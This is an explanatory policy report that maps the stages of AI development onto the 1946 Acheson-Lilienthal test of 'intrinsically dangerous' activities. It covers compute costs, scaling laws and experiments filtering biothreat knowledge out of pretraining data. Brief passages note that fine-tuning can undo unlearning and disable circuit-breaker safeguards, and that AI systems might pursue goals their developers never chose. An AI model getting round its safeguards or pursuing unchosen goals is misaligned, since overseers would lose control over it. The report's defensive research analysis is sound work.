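# Which stages of AI development could be classed as intrinsically dangerous

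## How an AI system is made, stage by stage

In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for controlling atomic energy written by advisers to the US State Department, proposed that an international body run the "intrinsically dangerous" activities and that nations and firms do the rest. Developing artificial intelligence (AI) also involves a series of distinct activities, from early research to everyday use. Which of these, if any, would need international control, meaning prohibition, licensing, inspection or operation under an agreement between states?

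This report concerns general-purpose AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can write text, produce code and operate a computer. Each is built around a model, a neural network in which layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce that error, many millions of times. The finished weights determine what the model does, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

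The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides development into six stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and updates after release. The table below adds the research that comes before these stages, and lists testing and the developer's own use of a model separately because a control regime could treat each differently.

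| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and small experiments | Ideas, code, computing time | Methods that look likely to work at full size | AI companies, universities |
| Data | Text, images and code from the internet; human labelling; text written by models | A cleaned training set | AI companies and their contractors |
| Pretraining | The training set; tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | A base model | A small number of large companies |
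| Post-training | The base model; chosen examples; tasks with a score | A model that follows instructions and works through problems | The company that did the pretraining, or anyone else with the weights |
| Testing | The model; sets of test tasks | Evidence of abilities and faults | The developer, outside evaluators, government institutes |
| Internal deployment | The model; the developer's own computer systems | Code, data and experiments, often for later models | The developer |
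| Release | The tested model | A paid service, or weights for anyone to download | The developer |
| Scaffolding | A model; ordinary software | An agent with tools and memory | The developer, other firms, individual programmers |
| Use | Requests; computing time | Text, code, actions on a computer | Anyone with access |

### Research and small experiments

Work on a new model begins long before the training run that produces it. Researchers test changes to the network's design, the training procedure or the data on a small scale, and keep the ones that seem likely to still work on a large one. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes a cost-benefit filter for experiments. Those that pass go to the people who decide on the big training runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before they commit the computing power (usually called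 "compute"). Developers often call the trials that prepare for a final run "derisking runs".

A single experiment may be cheap, but together experiments account for much of what developers spend on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of its released models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material generated by models.

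These shares are rough. A single video model accounts for about 40% of the MiniMax training estimate, and without that model's family the company's share falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

The compute needed to find a new method also varies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

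### Data

Developers and their contractors collect material from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful or private content and put the rest into a standard format. They can also take out texts that contain dangerous knowledge, so this is the earliest point at which a developer can influence what a model will know.

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training sets of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens and cites an estimate of 300 trillion for the world's total stock. Much of the cost at this stage is labour. Synthetic data shifts some of that cost to compute, because a model has to run to generate the text.

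### Pretraining, and how to measure it

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run. A language model learns to predict the next token in a stretch of text. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over trillions of tokens. In learning to predict well across so much material, the network picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of specialist knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

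The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication on a computer. A common rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six has a straightforward origin. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training program works out how to change the weights. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token; the rule then counts only those.) A model with 400 billion parameters, a size chosen here for illustration, and 15 trillion training tokens would need

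6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Denain and Wu convert such a FLOP count into dollars by dividing it by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour and multiplying the result by the hourly rent. Their standard chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, achieves 15% to 35% of that peak in pretraining, and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% of peak speed and $2.00 an hour, the model in the example takes about 40 million chip-hours and costs about $80 million. A cluster of 20,000 chips would finish it in twelve weeks. Across the full ranges of speed and rent, the cost runs from about $43 million to $200 million, so a FLOP count alone gives the cost only to within a factor of five.

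In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly fourteen times the example. It also estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models with no published figure may well have exceeded Grok 4's total. Several laws, including the European Union's AI Act, use a FLOP total to determine which models carry extra duties.

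### Post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to the weights after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions or a large collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or, for mathematics and programming, come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is right or the code runs.

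This second, checkable kind of training has produced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI describes the usual method as a multi-step pipeline that combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

The price of post-training depends heavily on which models a developer can already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model for about $10,000, using the outputs of a stronger model it already had, DeepSeek-R1. This technique, called distillation, has worked with as few as 1,000 examples, but it requires a stronger model to copy from. The $10,000 also excludes the cost of pretraining.

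For leading AI developers, the size of the final training run has become a poor guide to the total compute used in development. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably used more. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

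### Testing and internal deployment

To test a model, the developer runs it on sets of tasks and records what it can do, where it fails and whether users can get round its safeguards. Outside evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute sometimes do the same. Testing is mostly inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs, and does not change the weights. Elicitation, the effort to find out the most a model can do, adds to the compute needed because testers may give the model tools, longer runs or some extra training. Few figures are available for the total compute used in testing. Bengio and colleagues found that companies disclose little about their evaluations, and do so inconsistently.

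Staff often use a model before its public release, and some models are never released. Anthropic published a snapshot of this internal deployment in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 AI agents were running simultaneously on a single internal platform that August, according to a Korean digest on the developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, during one week in July, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

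### Release

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. The developer then sees the requests and can refuse some of them or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights. Anyone with suitable chips can then run this open-weight model privately and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it. Publishing the weights takes almost no compute because it only involves copying a file, whereas a developer selling access has to supply the computing for every customer.

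### Scaffolding and use

A model on its own only converts an input, such as text, an image or sound, into an output. Products add software around it. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Scaffolding is software of this kind that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts so that it can act as an agent. The software sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a command, such as a web search or a line of code. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished or the budget runs out. A single programmer can write a simple scaffold with hardly any compute. Running it takes more compute, because one task may call the model hundreds of times.

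Each call takes far less computation than training. Because the weights aren't adjusted, each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the 400-billion-parameter model above takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one chip at peak speed could do in less than a second. It would take about 45 billion such answers to match the computation of the pretraining run. OpenAI serves around one billion people, so 45 answers each would be enough. Reasoning models and agents generate far more text per task, so they reach that total sooner.

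Company accounts show the same shift. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, much less than it spent on research and development, but split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and Epoch AI infers that it spent a further $2.7 billion on inference. Both kinds of spending have grown very quickly since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Meanwhile, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost to users of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

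### Where the stages run into one another

In practice these activities overlap, especially training and use. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because a model must attempt a task before it can learn from the attempt. Denain and Wu call it "inference-heavy" and therefore assume that it uses less of a chip's peak speed than pretraining does. Training and use also share hardware. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours. An inspector who knew only that a data centre was running a model could not tell whether the outputs were going to customers or back into training.

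Finished models also help to make their successors. They write synthetic data and software, and they serve as teachers in distillation, sometimes for a competitor. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of development to its own systems. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase at the time. By October 2026, the French trade publication LeMagIT put the share at 90% in its headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

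Writing code is only part of research, and the figure for research as a whole is lower. According to Anthropic's broader index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. When a company works this way, using one model internally is already part of the research stage of the next.

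Development often continues after release. Developers keep fine-tuning models they already sell instead of pretraining new ones, and other people fine-tune models with open weights. A firm or hobbyist who downloads one of these models starts at post-training, because the original developer has already paid for pretraining, the most expensive run. They can then publish the altered weights for someone else to train further.

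## What makes an activity intrinsically dangerous

The term "intrinsically dangerous" comes from a board of five consultants who spent seven weeks in early 1946 looking for a way to keep atomic energy out of war. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the board. Its best-known member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the board's plan. It is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee had appointed the board.

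The board first studied a simpler plan, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. It concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security. Peaceful and military work on atomic energy share most of their steps. A reactor that supplies power may also make plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners meant to do later. By one estimate, a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the meters. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a motive to cheat too.

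The consultants proposed taking some activities out of national hands altogether. If only an international authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the ore is for. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light", because other governments could act without waiting to see where the ore went. The consultants did not want the authority to have a complete monopoly, however, because that would interfere with ordinary industry, lose public support and weaken the authority's contact with outside experts. The plan therefore needed a rule for deciding which activities the authority should take over.

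### The test of 1946

Under the board's rule, an activity is dangerous if it solves one of the three major problems of making atomic weapons, either as the installation stands or "by subtle alterations". The problems are:

1. obtaining the raw materials;
2. producing the explosive materials, plutonium and uranium-235, in suitable quality and quantity;
3. making these materials into a weapon.

An activity counts as dangerous if it solves even one of the problems, so a plant that produces plutonium qualifies even in a country with no ore to supply it and no workshop to assemble a bomb. The wording on alterations also covers plants that make nothing for bombs today but could after minor changes in how they run.

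On this basis the board listed four dangerous activities: prospecting for, mining and refining uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium); enriching uranium; running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it; and researching and developing atomic explosives. It listed three safe ones: using radioactive tracers, running small research reactors, and running larger power reactors on specially treated fuel.

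Mining is among the dangerous activities because uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Thorium can yield an explosive too, but only with uranium to start the process. Turning ore into a weapon also takes enrichment plants or reactors, and then a weapons works, but a country without uranium had no route to a bomb, however good its engineers. The consultants wrote that control would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron had served as well. Uranium also had few commercial uses in 1946, and rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, so controlling it would disturb little else. A bomb programme also needs steel, electricity and physicists, but so does the rest of an industrial economy, and the consultants did not list them.

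The clearest example of a safe activity is the use of tracers, which are radioactive materials that doctors, biologists and engineers follow through a body or a process. The board saw no safety reason to limit their use. Small reactors hold too little material for a bomb, in a form unsuited to one, and run at too low a power to make militarily significant amounts of plutonium. Someone who collected the fuel from many of them would still have no practical way to make a weapon.

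### Quantity, denaturing and the operator's intentions

The board judged reactors by how much material they held and whether that material was "denatured". Denaturing uranium or plutonium means adding another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight, which makes the material unsuitable for explosives but leaves it usable as reactor fuel. The isotopes behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Removing the added isotope takes a smaller plant of the same general type as the huge wartime works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

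An installation was safe if its material was denatured, it held too little for a bomb, and it did not produce large amounts of bomb material. If it had only one of the first two protections, it might still count as safe under some supervision. An installation was dangerous if it used or made large amounts of material that was not denatured.

The large power reactor was a marginal case. To make weapons from its denatured fuel, a government would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste products and the denaturant from the fuel, and build a weapons plant. The board estimated that this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs. It was willing to call such reactors safe if someone supervised their design, construction and operation. "Safe" here means that misuse would be slow and conspicuous, though still possible.

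The public soon credited denaturing with more than this. On 9 April 1946 the Department of State (1946) released a clarification by twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that a system of control based solely on denaturing could not provide adequate safety. Building the separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A government that already had such plants would need only some months, so other governments could rely on the longer delay only if they were confident that no such plants existed. Some denatured materials could also still be used to make a bomb, though a much weaker one.

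*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts at nuclear control, goes further and calls denaturing technically impossible. That claim is too broad for uranium, since most nuclear power stations now run on uranium with too little uranium-235 to explode. Safeguards trained into an AI model are also a kind of denaturant, and the time it takes to remove them matters most once the model's weights are public.

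Quantity and denaturing mattered because the consultants wanted "safe" to describe activities that, with a minimum of supervision, were physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever the people running them decided. By the same reasoning, a plutonium plant was dangerous even in the hands of a government with entirely peaceful plans. The board admitted that no complete atomic energy programme could meet its standard of safety. Safe power reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could produce, and those plants would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe reactors. About half of all atomic power would therefore remain under the international authority.

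The board also did not expect its lists to last. It wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence. Someone might find a way to use denatured material in a bomb, or to enrich uranium in plants far smaller than Oak Ridge. The authority therefore had to do its own research, because its inspectors could not recognise a factory using a process they had never heard of. Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, a news report from that summer, described keeping track of the shifting line as one of the authority's prime functions.

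The board's members saw no foreseeable way to reproduce on earth the fusion of light atoms that powers the sun. That view was soon outdated, because the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which works by fusion, in November 1952. The board's judgement about uranium still held, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

### Four questions for each stage of AI development

The 1946 test can be turned into four questions about any stage of AI development:

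1. Is it necessary to a dangerous system?
2. Is its product dangerous as it stands, or after slight alteration?
3. Can it be made safe whatever the operator wants?
4. Is there an amount below which it does not matter?

Applied to the original nuclear cases, they give these answers:

| Activity in 1946 | Necessary to every bomb? | Product dangerous, at once or after slight alteration? | Safe whatever the operator wants? | Harmless below some amount? | Board's verdict |
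|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | Yes | No, the ore needs long processing | No | Yes, though any unauthorised mine was a violation | Dangerous |
| Making plutonium in a reactor | No, uranium-235 also works | Yes | No | Yes, at low power | Dangerous |
| Research on atomic explosives | Yes | Yes, a weapon design | No | The board named no such amount | Dangerous |
| Large power reactor, denatured fuel | No | Only after two or three years' work | Nearly, with supervision | Yes, but one reactor holds enough for a few bombs | Safe, but marginal |
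| Small reactor, denatured fuel | No | No | Yes | Yes, and it stays below that amount | Safe |

The table shows that an activity can be dangerous without being necessary. A bomb can use either plutonium or uranium-235, so a country could do without either plutonium reactors or enrichment plants. The board classed both as dangerous because each solves the problem of producing explosive material. Uranium ore is far from being a weapon, but it is required for every bomb. An activity is therefore suspect if it is necessary or if its product is nearly a weapon, though a dependable physical safeguard or a small enough amount can clear it. This matters for AI because developers may be able to reach the same ability by different routes, such as a larger pretraining run or more reinforcement learning, and a route isn't safe just because they could avoid it.

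The questions are harder to apply to AI because it has no single equivalent of the bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists the harms that experts fear from malicious users of advanced AI, including biological weapons, cyberattacks on key infrastructure, market manipulation, false information and a takeover of the internet. If every harm on that list counted, a test modelled on the one of 1946 would class almost any software as dangerous. A reasonable bar is a catastrophic capability, meaning the ability to cause mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, or to give someone decisive help in doing so. An activity is then intrinsically dangerous if it supplies an essential part of such a capability, as it stands or after slight alteration, whatever its operator intends. The answers may still vary with the danger, since a stage that is essential to a model that can help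 design a pathogen may matter less to one that breaks into computer networks.

### Dual-use, high-risk and accident-prone

Several labels common in AI policy mean something different from "intrinsically dangerous". "Dual-use" describes anything with both civilian and military applications. All of atomic energy was dual-use in this sense, and the board's purpose was to identify which parts nations and firms could safely keep. Calling AI dual-use, as nearly everyone does, doesn't distinguish the parts they could safely keep from the parts they couldn't.

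A "high-risk use" is a setting in which errors or abuse would do serious harm. For example, the European Union's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. The same model may be harmless in a video game, so the label describes the setting rather than the model. An intrinsically dangerous activity is dangerous in any setting, which is why the board wanted to control mines and reactors whatever their owners planned to do with them.

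Being prone to accidents does not make an activity intrinsically dangerous in the board's sense. The board listed power reactors as safe, although a reactor can fail and contaminate its surroundings, because "safe" referred only to the making of weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) distinguishes accidents from misuse and from structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the incentives around it, as when companies cut back on safety to keep up with rivals.

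The boundary between accidents and intrinsic danger is less clear for AI. A reactor accident, however bad, does not produce an atomic bomb, and the 1946 test did not need to cover a product that might act on its own. Some researchers fear that an AI system could pursue goals its developers never chose, in which case an accident in development could itself be the catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues think many of AI's most severe dangers arise from the development process. For AI, the question about the operator's intentions therefore has to cover operators who mean well but lose control.

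### How well the nuclear analogy holds

Writers have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but Gibbons finds that the comparison with nuclear weapons has apparently prevailed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics of the comparison point to several differences, three of which bear directly on the four questions.

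*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium, which are "excludable", meaning that whoever controls them can keep others from getting them. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result.

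Others see enough similarity for the comparison to be useful. A 2024 comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists finds the two technologies more different than alike, but notes that both depend on finite physical inputs. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise regard the chip supply chain as a chokepoint that an agreement could use. Training a leading model does take a great many advanced chips, as the previous section showed, so chips currently meet the test of necessity. But unlike uranium, they give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and a large part of the economy uses them. The number of chips needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics.

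AI models are also easy to copy. Stolen plutonium shows up as missing from the inventory, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Anyone who has one copy can then make more. A harmless amount could therefore be defined by the computing power used to train or run a model, but hardly by the number of copies. Hatz notes that publishing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Gibbons cites a similar argument about the public release of AI models, and adds that the harm from AI comes downstream, when people use a released model for malicious ends.

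The closest entry on the 1946 lists is research on atomic explosives, which also produces information. The board doubted that policing could end the search for knowledge, and built its plan around materials. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that scientists of the time tried to dispel the popular belief in a single "atomic secret" by explaining that the basic science was already public and that a bomb also took industry, expertise and money. A stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or uranium-235, whereas stolen weights need only computers, which many firms already own or rent.

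The third difference is AI's general civilian value. The board could propose to keep half of all atomic power in international hands partly because no atomic power industry yet existed. Businesses and individuals worldwide already use AI, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Controlling AI would therefore cost far more and meet more opposition. These obstacles don't determine whether an activity is intrinsically dangerous, since it can be both valuable and intrinsically dangerous, as plutonium reactors were.

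But generality also makes AI harder to denature. According to the scientists' statement of April 1946, denaturing works because the properties that make a material useful as an explosive are partly different from those that make it useful as fuel. The useful and dangerous knowledge in an AI model may be harder to separate. Much of what helps a researcher design a vaccine could also help someone design a pathogen, so a developer who removed that knowledge would lose the help with vaccines too.

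Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in military value. A guest article in AI Frontiers calls the value of nuclear weapons binary, because even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Someone would therefore have to choose the threshold at which an AI product counts as "dangerous". Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more warheads once it is sure it could retaliate after an attack, but nobody has found a comparable plateau for AI, so the incentive to keep developing it may not weaken.

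Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences. It can supply concepts, warn of approaches that will fail, and widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to widen that range by reviving the idea of an international monopoly on the most advanced AI. Following the board's "red light" reasoning, they argue that an inspector who has to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing power will miss more violations than one who enforces a ban on an easily recognised class of activity. They also acknowledge that a state might capture the body that runs the monopoly, that poorer countries might distrust it, and that its historical model failed. They consider it too early to say whether a monopoly, a system of inspections or a limit on the spread of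 the technology would be most feasible, and current treaty proposals differ on the same point.

### The nuclear line and the Baruch Plan

Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology has no hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Critics of the analogy with AI sometimes assume that it does, and that AI differs in lacking one. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, finds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on opposing views of where the line lay. The thresholds came out of political, legal and technical negotiation, and states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

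The history of the board's lists supports her. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, revised the plan before presenting it. Mining and refining uranium had headed the board's list of dangerous activities. Baruch moved responsibility for both from the international authority to private industry, apparently in part to protect business, although the physics of uranium had not changed in those three months. Still, physics limited what could be negotiated, since no agreement could have made it possible to build a bomb from tracers or made uranium unnecessary. AI has fewer fixed limits of this kind, so negotiators would have to decide more of where the line falls and revise it more often.

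Baruch opened *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the commission on 14 June, by telling delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". The plan called for swift punishment of violators and would have ended the veto that permanent members of the UN Security Council held on atomic matters. A survey of Soviet resources would come first, and the United States would keep its bombs until a late stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with atomic weapons banned first and existing ones destroyed within three months. He also proposed keeping the veto. In December, ten delegations voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

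Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up. By mid-1946, each government was negotiating largely for propaganda. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to aim a preventive attack, a problem that better diplomacy might not have solved. The board had sorted activities into safe and dangerous partly to keep inspection light enough for governments to tolerate, but Stalin opposed any foreign inspectors on Soviet soil.

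## Pretraining

Most early attempts to regulate advanced AI focused on pretraining. In early 2025 Caputo found that nearly every major law in force or in draft assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities. The argument for treating this stage as intrinsically dangerous has three premises:

1. A model's general ability grows with the compute spent on training it.
2. Later stages can only work on what pretraining has supplied.
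3. Large pretraining runs are few, costly and visible.

If all three are true, pretraining plays roughly the same role in advanced AI as uranium mining did in the atomic bomb, because nobody can skip it and inspectors can find it.

### Scaling laws

The link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes. They concern the loss, a measure of a model's error. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next, and high when it does not. As compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve. A common form of the curve, with the same terms as the one in *More Than Seeing* (2026), is

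L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^β

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. Researchers fit the other three numbers to a series of training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the run, C₀ sets the scale, and β determines how fast the loss falls. Because β is small, each improvement takes more compute than the one before. With an illustrative β of 0.15, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above E, and halving that loss takes about a hundred times the compute.

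A developer can fit the curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it. The forecast assumes that the training set grows with the model, and a widely used rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the world's estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some fifty times the size of Grok 4's. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs would reach that size in about two and a half years, after which developers would have to reuse text or generate more.

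Caputo notes that a model's loss correlates reasonably well with its practical abilities, but that models sometimes show abilities nobody predicted. A company may therefore be able to predict the loss of its next model quite precisely without knowing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

### How well compute predicts ability

Training compute also predicts test scores, though less exactly. Epoch AI finds that general ability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. For major developers, scores rose less than half as steeply with compute among the larger half of the models as among the smaller half, even after an adjustment for scores near 100%. Scores also varied by developer.

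*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that only the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. An S-shaped curve described this ceiling well, with a calibration error of 2.2% on models unlike those used to fit it. Below the ceiling, models with similar compute had widely different scores. Pretraining thus seems to limit what a developer can achieve, while later work determines how close the model comes to that limit.

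The evidence is thinner for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, because companies seldom publish their compute. For this reason, the trend reported in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) leaves out many of the best performers, such as OpenAI's o1. GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-4.5, although its final training run was probably smaller. Bengio and colleagues conclude that improvements increasingly come from post-training, but that more compute in pretraining still helps. Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A leading model is still more capable than one trained with a hundredth as much compute, but compute is a poor predictor of which leading model is the most capable.

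### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, state the second premise strongly. They hold that pretraining gives a model abilities almost indiscriminately, and that post-training only brings them out in a usable form. One piece of evidence is that "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, can usually be reversed by a few steps of fine-tuning on the same subject. This suggests that the knowledge never left the weights.

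A more direct test is to leave the dangerous material out of the training set. If the knowledge originates in pretraining, the model should lack it, and ordinary later training should not restore it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers were from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without a filter. They built the filter by using a language model to extract telltale terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in a short final phase of training. Filtering added less than 1%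 to the computation.

The main measure was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is fairly harmless but close to what a bioweapons programme would need. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version that scored each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this version, and their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning showed no decline.

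The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia text. This failed, although it quickly disabled "circuit breaking", a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on biothreat texts was more effective, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with only post-training safeguards. The second premise therefore passes the test for factual knowledge, because models that were not trained on the relevant texts lacked the knowledge and general training did not supply it.

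Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own models when it removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in science, prose or code. Results depended on the classifier used to identify harmful documents. When the researchers added a second classifier, which had done best on artificial test documents, accuracy on the harmful questions rose slightly.

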